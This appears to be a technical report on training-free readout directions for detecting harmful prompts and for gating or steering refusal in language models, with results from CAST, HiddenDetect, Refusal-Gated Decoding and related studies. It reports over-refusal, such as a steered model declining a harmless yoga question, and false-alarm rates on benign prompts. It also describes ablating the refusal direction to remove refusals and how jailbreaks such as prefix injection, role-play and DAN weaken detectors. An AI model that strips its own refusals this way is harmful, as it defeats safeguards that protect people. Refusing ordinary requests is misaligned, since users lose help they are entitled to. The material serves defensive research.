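# Reusing training-free readout directions to control language models across datasets and architectures

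## What is a training-free readout direction, and what does reusing one mean?

A readout direction is a list of numbers used to turn a language model's internal state into a score for some property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. A program computes the score by multiplying each number in the direction by the corresponding number in the model's internal state and adding up the products. It can then act on the score, for instance by blocking the answer. A direction is training-free if it was computed by averaging or lookup, without optimising anything. Such directions take little compute to make, and it is tempting to reuse them on a new kind of request or in a different model.

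Computing the score requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the published evidence comes from open-weight models. Most of these models are much smaller than the systems the leading companies sell.

### Activations, positions and templates

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token using a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical model. It represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer computes an update from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. After the last layer,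 an output matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Chat models use a template that marks where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. Researchers often read activations at the template tokens after the user's text because, although these tokens carry no content of their own, the model has read the full request by then and is about to answer. The tokens also affect behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with them and 58.9% without. Moving the reading point by a few tokens can change the property that a score measures. In the same experiments, activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token clustered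 by whether the model refused.

### The difference of two averages

The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts, one with the property and one without. Run the model on both, record the activation at a fixed layer and position for each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

r = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The score of a new activation h is the dot product r̂·h, and comparing the score with a threshold gives a decision. A simple threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Using this threshold is equivalent to choosing the average nearer to h.

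Two interventions use the same vector. Steering replaces h with h + αr, where α sets the strength. This moves the activation toward the positive class, or away from it if α is negative. Ablation replaces h with h − (r̂·h)r̂, which removes the component of h along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. An operator can also make either intervention conditional on the score.

As a simplified example with three coordinates, suppose the positive average is (3, 1, 0) and the negative average is (1, 1, 2). Their difference is r = (2, 0, −2), which has length 2.83, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.707, 0, −0.707).

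| Activation | Coordinates | Score on r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive average | (3, 1, 0) | 2.12 |
| Negative average | (1, 1, 2) | −0.707 |
| Midpoint, used as threshold | (2, 1, 1) | 0.707 |
| New activation | (2.5, 0, 1) | 1.06 |
| New activation after steering, α = 1 | (4.5, 0, −1) | 3.89 |
| New activation after ablation | (1.75, 0, 1.75) | 0 |

The new activation scores 1.06, above 0.707, so the rule flags it. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages. Ablation sets every score to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. Zero falls between the two averages in this example, but in a real model both averages may be well above or well below it.

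Papers scale steering and measure alignment differently, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) steers with αr̂ instead of αr, which puts its α on a different scale. It also measures alignment by the cosine between h and r, which ignores the length of h.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and most later work on refusal directions builds on that paper. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens therefore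 yields 160 candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept one vector per model that had a strong effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the test set JailbreakBench. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because changing the component changed the behaviour, these results are causal evidence. A detector's accuracy is weaker evidence, since a score can track refusal perfectly without playing any part in producing it.

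The strength of the effect varied, even within a model family. Adding the direction brought the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B. Log-odds of zero mean that refusing and answering are equally likely. The best layer and token position for reading the direction also varied. The chosen layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. The best vector came from the last token of the prompt in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier template token in the other four.

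Arditi and colleagues presented the result as an existence proof. They warned that their extraction method relied on heuristics, that the findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the meaning of the vectors remained unclear, since a "refusal direction" might equally represent harm or danger. Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, though steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. This is mildly encouraging for reuse, since a transferred vector need not match one exact direction. It also means that two refusal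 directions can both work and still be quite different.

### What "training-free" promises

"Training-free" describes only how the vector is computed. The computation uses no loss function, changes no weights, and needs little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a study of 12 models from four families, found that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent.

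A trained probe, by contrast, is typically a logistic regression. It computes a probability from w·h + c, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to classify the labelled activations as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference in means depends only on the two class averages, while a probe learns from every training activation and can separate the classes better where the averages are a poor guide. For example, if one coordinate differs a lot between the averages but varies even more within each class, the difference in means still gives it a large weight, while a probe can learn to discount it.

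Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used both methods in one study of AI agents that call software tools. To test whether models represent unsafe tool use, they took the normalised mean difference at each layer and measured how often it ranked the unsafe member of a matched pair above the safe one. This reached 0.98 in general-purpose models. They then trained a regularised logistic regression for the detector they proposed to deploy, choosing the layer and regularisation strength on validation data. Using both methods is sensible because a mean difference quickly tests whether the information is there, while a probe is worth the extra work when the goal is accuracy on a known kind of data.

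Finding a direction by difference in means takes human judgment, although *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the method as requiring none. The subtraction is mechanical, but somebody has to decide how to sort the examples and which layer, position and threshold to use. The sorting rule affects the result, and it varies between papers. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Arditi and colleagues optimised no weights, but they searched a large set of candidates against validation prompts, which took about an hour for the largest models.

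These choices can matter more than the arithmetic. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared mean-difference directions from the same layer, using activations from either the last token of a prompt inside the chat template or the maximum over token positions. The directions were nearly orthogonal, and removing one left the other essentially intact, though each described a real difference between harmful and benign prompts. A direction is therefore of little use to others without a record of how it was extracted.

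### Signs and opening words

Other training-free readouts don't average over labelled prompts. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use only the sign of each coordinate of an activation. They run every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and store the resulting signs. To define a concept, they choose some anchor words and keep the coordinates where the share of positive signs among those words differs from the share in the rest of the vocabulary by at least 50 percentage points. A new activation's score is the fraction of kept coordinates whose sign matches the anchor words' pattern. Up to a shift and a rescaling, this score is a dot product that uses the activation's signs instead of its values.

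The anchors for a harm detector were a few words for weapons and violence, contrasted with a benign background. Nalagatla and colleagues read the score at the last token of the prompt and report that it separated harmful from benign prompts on eight models with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. When the benign prompts had violent wording, such as a request to kill a runaway computer process, seven of the eight models still reached 0.86 to 0.95 within the first 19% of the layers.

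However, the test used only ten prompts per group, and the reported range takes the better of two early layers for each model. For example, Mamba-2.8B scored 0.97 at 6% of depth and 0.81 at 12%. A more reliable comparison used labelled data on toxic text. A simple count over signs peaked at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a trained probe, so discarding the magnitudes and skipping the optimisation lowered the score by a few points at most.

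In the same work, flipping a concept's signs while the model ran lowered the scores of the concept's words, but forcing the signs toward the pattern did not induce the concept. To do that, Nalagatla and colleagues had to derive a second pattern from the output matrix. They tested language models of up to 32 billion parameters. A coordinate's importance for writing was almost uncorrelated with its importance for reading (rank correlation 0.01 to 0.11). In the refusal experiments, one vector both separated the prompts and changed the behaviour, but not every readout can do both.

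An even simpler readout uses the model's own next-token probabilities. Chat models tend to open refusals with a few stock phrases, so the probability of those openings at the end of the prompt estimates the chance of a refusal before the model writes anything. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of a short list of opening tokens to get P, then use the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), as a proxy that takes less compute than generating full replies. For Llama-3, the list contains only "I". *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for dialogue research, shows why this can work. In Llama-3 8B, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first word after harmful requests, while the most likely first word after harmless ones, "Here", reached 0.26.

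This approach has several weaknesses. Someone must list the refusal words by hand, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out, and the list changes with the model family. "I" also opens many helpful answers. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), "I" still had an average log-probability of −1.37 (a probability of about 0.25) across 658 rewritten prompts that drew no detectable refusal. The word that signals refusal may also come later in the reply. In the refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot" or a similar word is the seventh. A longer phrase is more specific but misses refusals with other wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" on Llama-3.2-3B. That phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled replies, but its probability reached a mediocre AUROC of 0.764.

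### Three kinds of reuse

Reusing a direction means reusing the vector along with its layer, token position, template and threshold, and also its strength when steering. Any of these can fail in the new setting while the others still work.

Reusing a direction is also different from repeating the procedure that produced it. Arditi and colleagues ran the same procedure on 13 models and obtained 13 vectors. Their success shows that the procedure works widely, but not whether any one of the vectors would have an effect in another model. A vector computed from a model's own activations is that model's native direction, and a vector brought in from elsewhere is a transferred direction. When a native direction is available, it is the natural baseline for judging a transferred one.

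The mildest form of reuse applies a direction to new data in the same model. A team extracts the direction from one collection of harmful and harmless prompts, then applies it to a collection written by other people, with different topics and phrasing. The activations still come from the same network, so the vector is compatible with them. But it may capture more than harmfulness, because the averages used to compute it reflect every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in length, style or subject that have nothing to do with harm.

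Developers also update their models, and an operator may want to reuse an old direction on the new version. If the update leaves the number of layers and the width of the activations unchanged, the operator can still compute a score with the old vector. But training has shifted the activations by an unknown amount, and the vector will produce a score even if it no longer tracks anything meaningful.

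A vector taken from one model may have the wrong length for an unrelated model. Among the models that Nalagatla and colleagues tested, activations have 2,560 coordinates in Gemma 3-4B, 4,096 in Mistral 7B and 5,120 in Qwen3-32B, and a dot product between vectors of different lengths is undefined. Qwen 3.5-4B has the same width as Gemma, so the dot product is defined, but the two models learned their coordinates in separate training runs, and nothing makes the hundredth coordinate of one correspond to the hundredth of the other. Reuse across families therefore requires some way to translate the vector, and the settings used with it need adjusting too. Nalagatla and colleagues built new steering patterns for every model and still could not use the same threshold for switching steering off, because Gemma's value of 0.70 made the intervention too strong in the other models, which ended up with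 values from 0.50 to 0.85.

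## How does a direction become a gate, a refusal or a veto?

A gate intervenes in the model's run only if a readout score crosses a threshold. The program computes this score at a chosen layer and token position.

The simplest intervention is a veto, in which the program discards the request and returns a fixed refusal, or blocks an action that an AI agent was about to take. The program can instead add a refusal direction to the activations so that the model writes the refusal itself. It can also pass the case to a slower check, such as a separate classifier or a human reviewer, which makes sense when the score is too close to the threshold to trust.

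Always-on steering skips the comparison. Adding a switch, g, to the steering formula covers both cases:

h′ = h + g·α·v

Here v is the steering direction and α its strength. In always-on steering, g equals 1 for every prompt. With a gate, g equals 1 when the score crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise. Without a gate, a refusal vector pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues used one this way to make Gemma decline a question about yoga.

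A gate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a gate catches nine of them while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It will intervene on about 50 harmless requests, more than five for every harmful one it catches. When harmful requests are rare, a small change in the threshold can therefore affect far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Separate vectors for detecting and steering

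In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used one vector to decide when to steer a model and another to steer it. Their method, CAST, has a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful ones, and a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusal. The program checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, the program adds v at the chosen layers for every token the model then generates.

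The score is the cosine between the activation h and its projection onto c. Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection. Without it, the score would equal the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The score measures how closely h lies along the line through c, in either direction, so harmful prompts can have lower scores than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. At other layers or in other models, the gate may have to fire when the score is above a threshold instead.

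Both vectors come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Lee and colleagues pool the activations of the two contrasting groups, centre them and take the first component. That component will resemble the difference in means if the contrast between the groups is the largest source of variation, but otherwise it can capture something else. The method is more complex than averaging, but it fits no classifier and changes no weights.

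Lee and colleagues built the behaviour vector by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, then averaging activations over the opening words. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and averaged activations over all the tokens. They warn that averaging over whole prompts could introduce a length bias. They then used a grid search to find the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the harmful prompts from the everyday ones, and set the steering layers and strength by hand.

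They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from the benchmark Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Always-on steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
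| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

The gate kept most of the gain on harmful prompts and nearly eliminated the extra refusals on harmless ones, but it missed some harmful prompts, about 15 points' worth in Hermes 2 Pro. The test was fairly easy because the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench questions and the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, with no hard negatives worded like harmful requests.

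Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for categories other than harm, including hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them in rules such as "refuse if the prompt concerns hate speech or legal opinions". Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one category, including topics absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is further in meaning from the other categories.

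The settings did not carry over between models. Useful thresholds in Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1 for various conditions, while the harmfulness gate in Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so models with the same dimensions can need different thresholds. Later users of CAST repeated the search. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of selective refusal, searched the first 15 layers of each model (or the first half of shallower ones) for the best layer and threshold, and for whether the gate should trigger above or below that threshold. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for side effects of activation edits, gave CAST the same refusal vector and strength as always-on steering but selected the gate on validation data.

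### Reading refusal words from the middle layers

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that take images as well as text. They started from a list of refusal words instead of averaging over harmful and harmless prompts. They first collected frequent refusal words from the models' replies to harmful image-and-text prompts. They then passed each layer's activations through the output matrix and added any new refusal-related tokens among the five highest-scoring ones. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "unfortunately" and "warning".

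The refusal vector r has one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for all others. To score a layer, the program multiplies the activation at the last prompt token by the output matrix W and takes the cosine with r:

F = (hW · r) / (|hW| |r|)

The numerator can be written as h · (Wr), where Wr is the sum of the output-matrix columns for the 20 tokens. Wr is therefore a readout direction obtained by lookup, although the denominator also rescales the result.

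Jiang and colleagues chose the layers using small sets of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average F for the unsafe prompts and the average for the safe ones. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this gap was wider than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the area under its F curve across the range, and the prompt counts as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets.

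| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

These AUROC values were higher than those of every other detector that Jiang and colleagues compared. GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, averaged 0.798 on LLaVA. The near-perfect results on MM-SafetyBench are less informative than they look because the safe examples came from MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills whose questions have little in common with the attacks. XSTest is the better guide to behaviour on difficult harmless requests because its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts target exaggerated refusals. Scores on XSTest fell to between 0.762 and 0.868.

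Detection depended heavily on the choice of layers. On FigImg, where the harmful request appears as text inside an image, the selected layers reached an AUROC of 0.830 in LLaVA, compared with 0.640 for all layers and 0.502, about chance, for only the layers outside the selected range. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also weakened the refusal signal and delayed its peak to later layers, especially when they included generated images. This is a problem for any detector that relies on refusal, because the most important prompts to catch suppress the signal. Latent Guard, the detector proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, uses a harmfulness signal instead.

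HiddenDetect flags prompts but does not stop or steer the model. Its AUROC results measure ranking across all thresholds, so they don't show how many harmless prompts an operator would block at any one threshold.

### Two thresholds and a fallback

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses a gate more narrowly, to preserve refusals that a model would already make. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. A higher "temperature" flattens the probabilities, which makes the text more varied but also makes the model more likely to answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. The study covered seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With ten samples per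 prompt, the models gave at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model.

The main method detects refusals from the model's text, not its activations. The model starts a greedy reply, and after each token the program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text can no longer match any of them, the program discards it so that it can't influence the answer, then samples a new reply at high temperature. If the text stays compatible with an opening, the program returns the greedy refusal.

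A variant called RGD-residual reads the activation at the last prompt token and often avoids the trial reply altogether. It uses a trained logistic classifier, so its readout is not training-free, but it shows how a gate can pass on uncertain cases. The classifier estimates the probability that the model would refuse, and the program applies two thresholds:

- Above the high threshold, the program returns the greedy response.
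- Below the low threshold, it samples at high temperature straight away.
- Between the thresholds, it runs the text check.

Calibration data determine both thresholds. The high threshold is the lowest value that gives at least 98% precision on cases that the text check would have missed. The low threshold is the highest value that lets no more than 0.5% of refusals skip the check. If no value meets the criterion for a threshold, the program disables the corresponding shortcut.

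At a temperature of 2.0, the text method raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and increased median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts that the model did not refuse. It left at least 98.1% of those prompts on ordinary sampling. Detectors that screen for harmful prompts preserved a similar share of refusals but used greedy decoding for up to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered. RGD-residual made similar routing choices to the text method and added at most 0.5% to the response time. Neither version prevents a harmful answer that the model would give under greedy decoding, because both are built to reproduce the model's greedy behaviour.

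### Steering compared with stopping

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a gate on models that handle context in different ways. The models included transformers, which use attention, and state-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size running state. They also included RWKV-6, another recurrent design, and Zamba2, a hybrid of state-space layers and attention.

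Bosco and Srinivasan's gate reads a layer's update before the model adds it to the residual stream, a point they call the write site. A logistic classifier there scores the prompt once, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the program adds a refusal direction for the whole reply. The refusal direction is an ordinary difference in means. It has to be separate from the classifier's own direction, which detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it. They don't check each new token because the tokens after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so the check would keep triggering and push every reply towards refusal.

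They compared this gate with always-on steering along the same direction on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. The attack was prefix injection, which is meant to make the model begin its reply as if it were complying. Attack success is the share of replies that a judge model rates unsafe.

| Method on Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts with alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
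| No defence | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 12.0% |

In this test the direction provided all the protection, and the gate limited the harm to ordinary users. There were no extra refusals, partly because Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the classifier on harmless prompts of the same kind. On OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult set, the classifier wrongly flagged 21% of harmless prompts, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

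Bosco and Srinivasan also tried the simplest alternative, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same classifier fires. It matched the steering gate, with 0% attack success under a keyword-based check and 47.5% refusals on OR-Bench-hard. They therefore present steering as a test of what the direction controls and do not claim that it is the better defence.

Steering can also fail where a fixed refusal would not. In a role-play attack on Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 steered replies opened with a disclaimer, but some then gave the harmful instructions, and attack success fell only from 81.5% to 30.0%. In Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. Steering also needs a model that has learned to refuse, whereas a veto needs only a reliable detector. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, the classifier flagged every harmful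 prompt in the test, but steering could not produce refusals without making the text unreadable.

Bosco and Srinivasan's version of CAST performed much worse than the original. On Falcon-Mamba, it left attack success at 100%, but only 9.5% of its replies to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge counted the broken text as compliance. Their version used their own trained trigger and took its steering direction from the residual stream, while Lee and colleagues had tuned the layers and strength for each model. The difference in strength probably explains part of the gap. In a test of 40 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a residual-stream direction at 5% of the activation's length cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept the text fully coherent. At 10%, the text began to break down. Steering in the residual stream can therefore work, but it left much less room for error.

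### A recipe for a new architecture

Bosco and Srinivasan set out their procedure as five steps, for use with a small set of contrasting harmful and harmless prompts:

1. Find the component whose output clearly separates the two groups. In a transformer they used the attention output, and in a state-space model the output of the block that updates the running state.
2. Train a probe at each layer, rank the layers by AUROC on held-out prompts, and keep the top few.
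3. At the chosen component, compute the mean refusal direction and fit the classifier that triggers the gate.
4. Try several steering strengths, or gains, on held-out prompts and keep the largest that leaves the text coherent. Their check rejects a reply if fewer than half of its two-word sequences are distinct or if one word makes up more than 30% of it.
5. Score each prompt once, and steer the whole reply if the score crosses the threshold.

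The third step depends heavily on the training prompts. A classifier trained on plain prompts learned to recognise jailbreak templates and fired on every harmless prompt wrapped in one, in both transformers and at both sites in the hybrid. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training set fixed this everywhere except at the hybrid's state-space site, which ended up without a usable trigger.

The following results are for prefix injection, with the gain that Bosco and Srinivasan used for each model.

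| Model | Component | Gain | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (state-space) | block output | 4 | 98.0% → 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B (transformer) | attention output | 2 | 98.0% → 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | attention output | 2 | 25.0% → 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | time-mix output | 16 | 47.5% → 27.5% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | attention output | 8 | 31.7% → 0.0% |
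| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | state-space output | 16 | 31.7% → 5.0% |

The evidence for RWKV-6 is weak because it comes from 40 prompts and the before-and-after confidence intervals overlap. A well-known role-play prompt called DAN also reduced the RWKV-6 classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

The gains differ so much partly because the activations differ in size. Outputs at the chosen component had an average length of about 27 in RWKV-6 and 0.79 in Mistral, so adding two units is a far larger relative change in Mistral. The effect of a gain also depends on the layer. In Zamba2's state-space component, a gain of 16 lowered attack success from 27.5% to 5.0% at early layers but raised it to 40.0% at middle layers.

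Copying one model's layer-ranking method and gain together failed even between two state-space models of the same size. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan ranked layers by how well the block output separated harmful from harmless prompts. In the separately trained Falcon3-Mamba-7B, that ranking selected early layers, and only 65.5% of steered replies were coherent at Falcon-Mamba's gain of 4. When they instead ranked layers by step size, which controls how strongly each token updates the running state, the selected layers worked at the same gain. Attack success for requests framed as fiction fell from 56.0% to 4.5%, and every reply was coherent. The original ranking also worked when they reduced the gain to 1.

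### Reusing the recipe and reusing the vector

All four designs worked on more than one model, but in these experiments they mostly reused a procedure, and none took its vector from another model.

| Design | Reused across models | Recomputed for each model |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Contrasting prompts, scoring formula, search method | Both vectors, layers, threshold, direction of comparison, steering strength |
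| HiddenDetect | Method for listing refusal words, scoring formula, rule for choosing layers | Direction from the model's output matrix, range of layers |
| Refusal-Gated Decoding | Basic list of refusal openings, calibration criteria | Additional openings; for RGD-residual, the classifier and both thresholds |
| Bosco and Srinivasan's gate | The five steps, coherence check | Component, layers, steering direction, trigger, gain |

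The word list in HiddenDetect comes closest to something that can be reused across models, but a token such as "sorry" has a different entry in each model's output matrix, so the same list produces a different direction in each model's activation space.

These results, like those for the 13 vectors of Arditi and colleagues, do not show whether a vector from one model would work in another. Bosco and Srinivasan tested that in separate experiments, using a fitted map between models.

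Repeating a recipe usually takes little computing time. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their CAST experiments within an hour, most of it spent on the grid search. Getting data from the target model may be harder. CAST needs labelled prompts for every condition, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* needs the model's own replies labelled as refusals or answers, and Bosco and Srinivasan's gate needs held-out prompts to choose layers and check coherence. A transferred vector could save some of this labelling, but the operator would still need data from the target model to set the threshold and, for steering, the gain.

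## What would show that a direction has transferred?

To show that a transferred direction works in a new setting, researchers have to compare it with alternatives on data that was not used to build it. The right comparison depends on what the operator wants the direction to do.

| Claim | Measurement | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score still ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones | AUROC on new datasets | Native direction | Random or shuffled directions |
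| The gate still works | Detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance | Native direction with its own threshold | Flagging the same share of inputs at random |
| Steering still works | Change in the model's behaviour | Native direction at a suitable strength | Random directions of the same length |

Success on one row does not imply success on the others. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) draws a similar distinction for monitors of AI agents, and treats accurate alarms as insufficient evidence that intervening helps.

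### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often test a detector on randomly chosen rows from the datasets they used to build it. The detector can then do well by recognising where a prompt came from. For example, if every email in the datasets is harmless, the detector can classify emails correctly just by recognising that they are emails.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. He trained a logistic probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the pooled AUROC from these tests with the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation, which mixes rows from every dataset.

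| Model | Random rows held out | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could tell the two apart by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points even on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts.

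Fomin also tried a training-free detector, but avoiding optimisation did not make it independent of its source data. The detector measures an activation's distance from each class average and adjusts for how the activations vary. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It did much worse than the probe on two sets of attacks hidden in emails and documents, though it raised fewer false alarms on ordinary emails (7.3% against 17.4%).

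The held-out data also has to differ enough from the training data. When Fomin removed both collections of plainly harmful requests from training instead of one at a time, accuracy on those requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Duplicates cause a similar problem. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset for predicting refusals also appeared in the training set. Input length matters too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long.

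### A ceiling and a floor

An AUROC of 0.80 means little by itself. Suppose the target model's native direction reaches 0.95, the transferred direction reaches 0.80 and random directions average 0.50. The share of performance recovered is:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 67%

Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 to get 84% would be misleading, because a useless direction with an AUROC of 0.50 would get 53% on the same measure.

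The percentage should be reported with the three raw numbers used to calculate it. If the baseline were 0.50, the native direction scored 0.60 and the transferred one scored 0.58, the share would be 80%, but neither direction would be much use. The native direction should also get as many examples and as thorough a search over layers as the transferred one had. Otherwise the native score will be too low and the transfer will look better than it is.

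When random directions set the floor, the spread of their scores matters more than the average. Reversing a random direction turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30, so the average over many draws will be close to 0.50 on any dataset. But if one random direction in five reaches 0.80, a transferred direction with the same score is unremarkable. A stricter control shuffles the labels and recomputes the difference in means. The resulting vector no longer represents the property, but it still tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most. Researchers should also fix the sign of the transferred direction before the test, since choosing it afterwards would let them report an AUROC of 0.30 as 0.70.

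Random controls can also show that a small effect is specific to the directions being tested. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset, and performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions instead changed performance by an average of 0.02 points over ten trials.

### Comparing with the text alone

The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't add information about the request, but they may make the existing information easier to extract. To test this, researchers can compare the direction with a text classifier trained on the same examples. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words or short phrases that give rare ones more weight.

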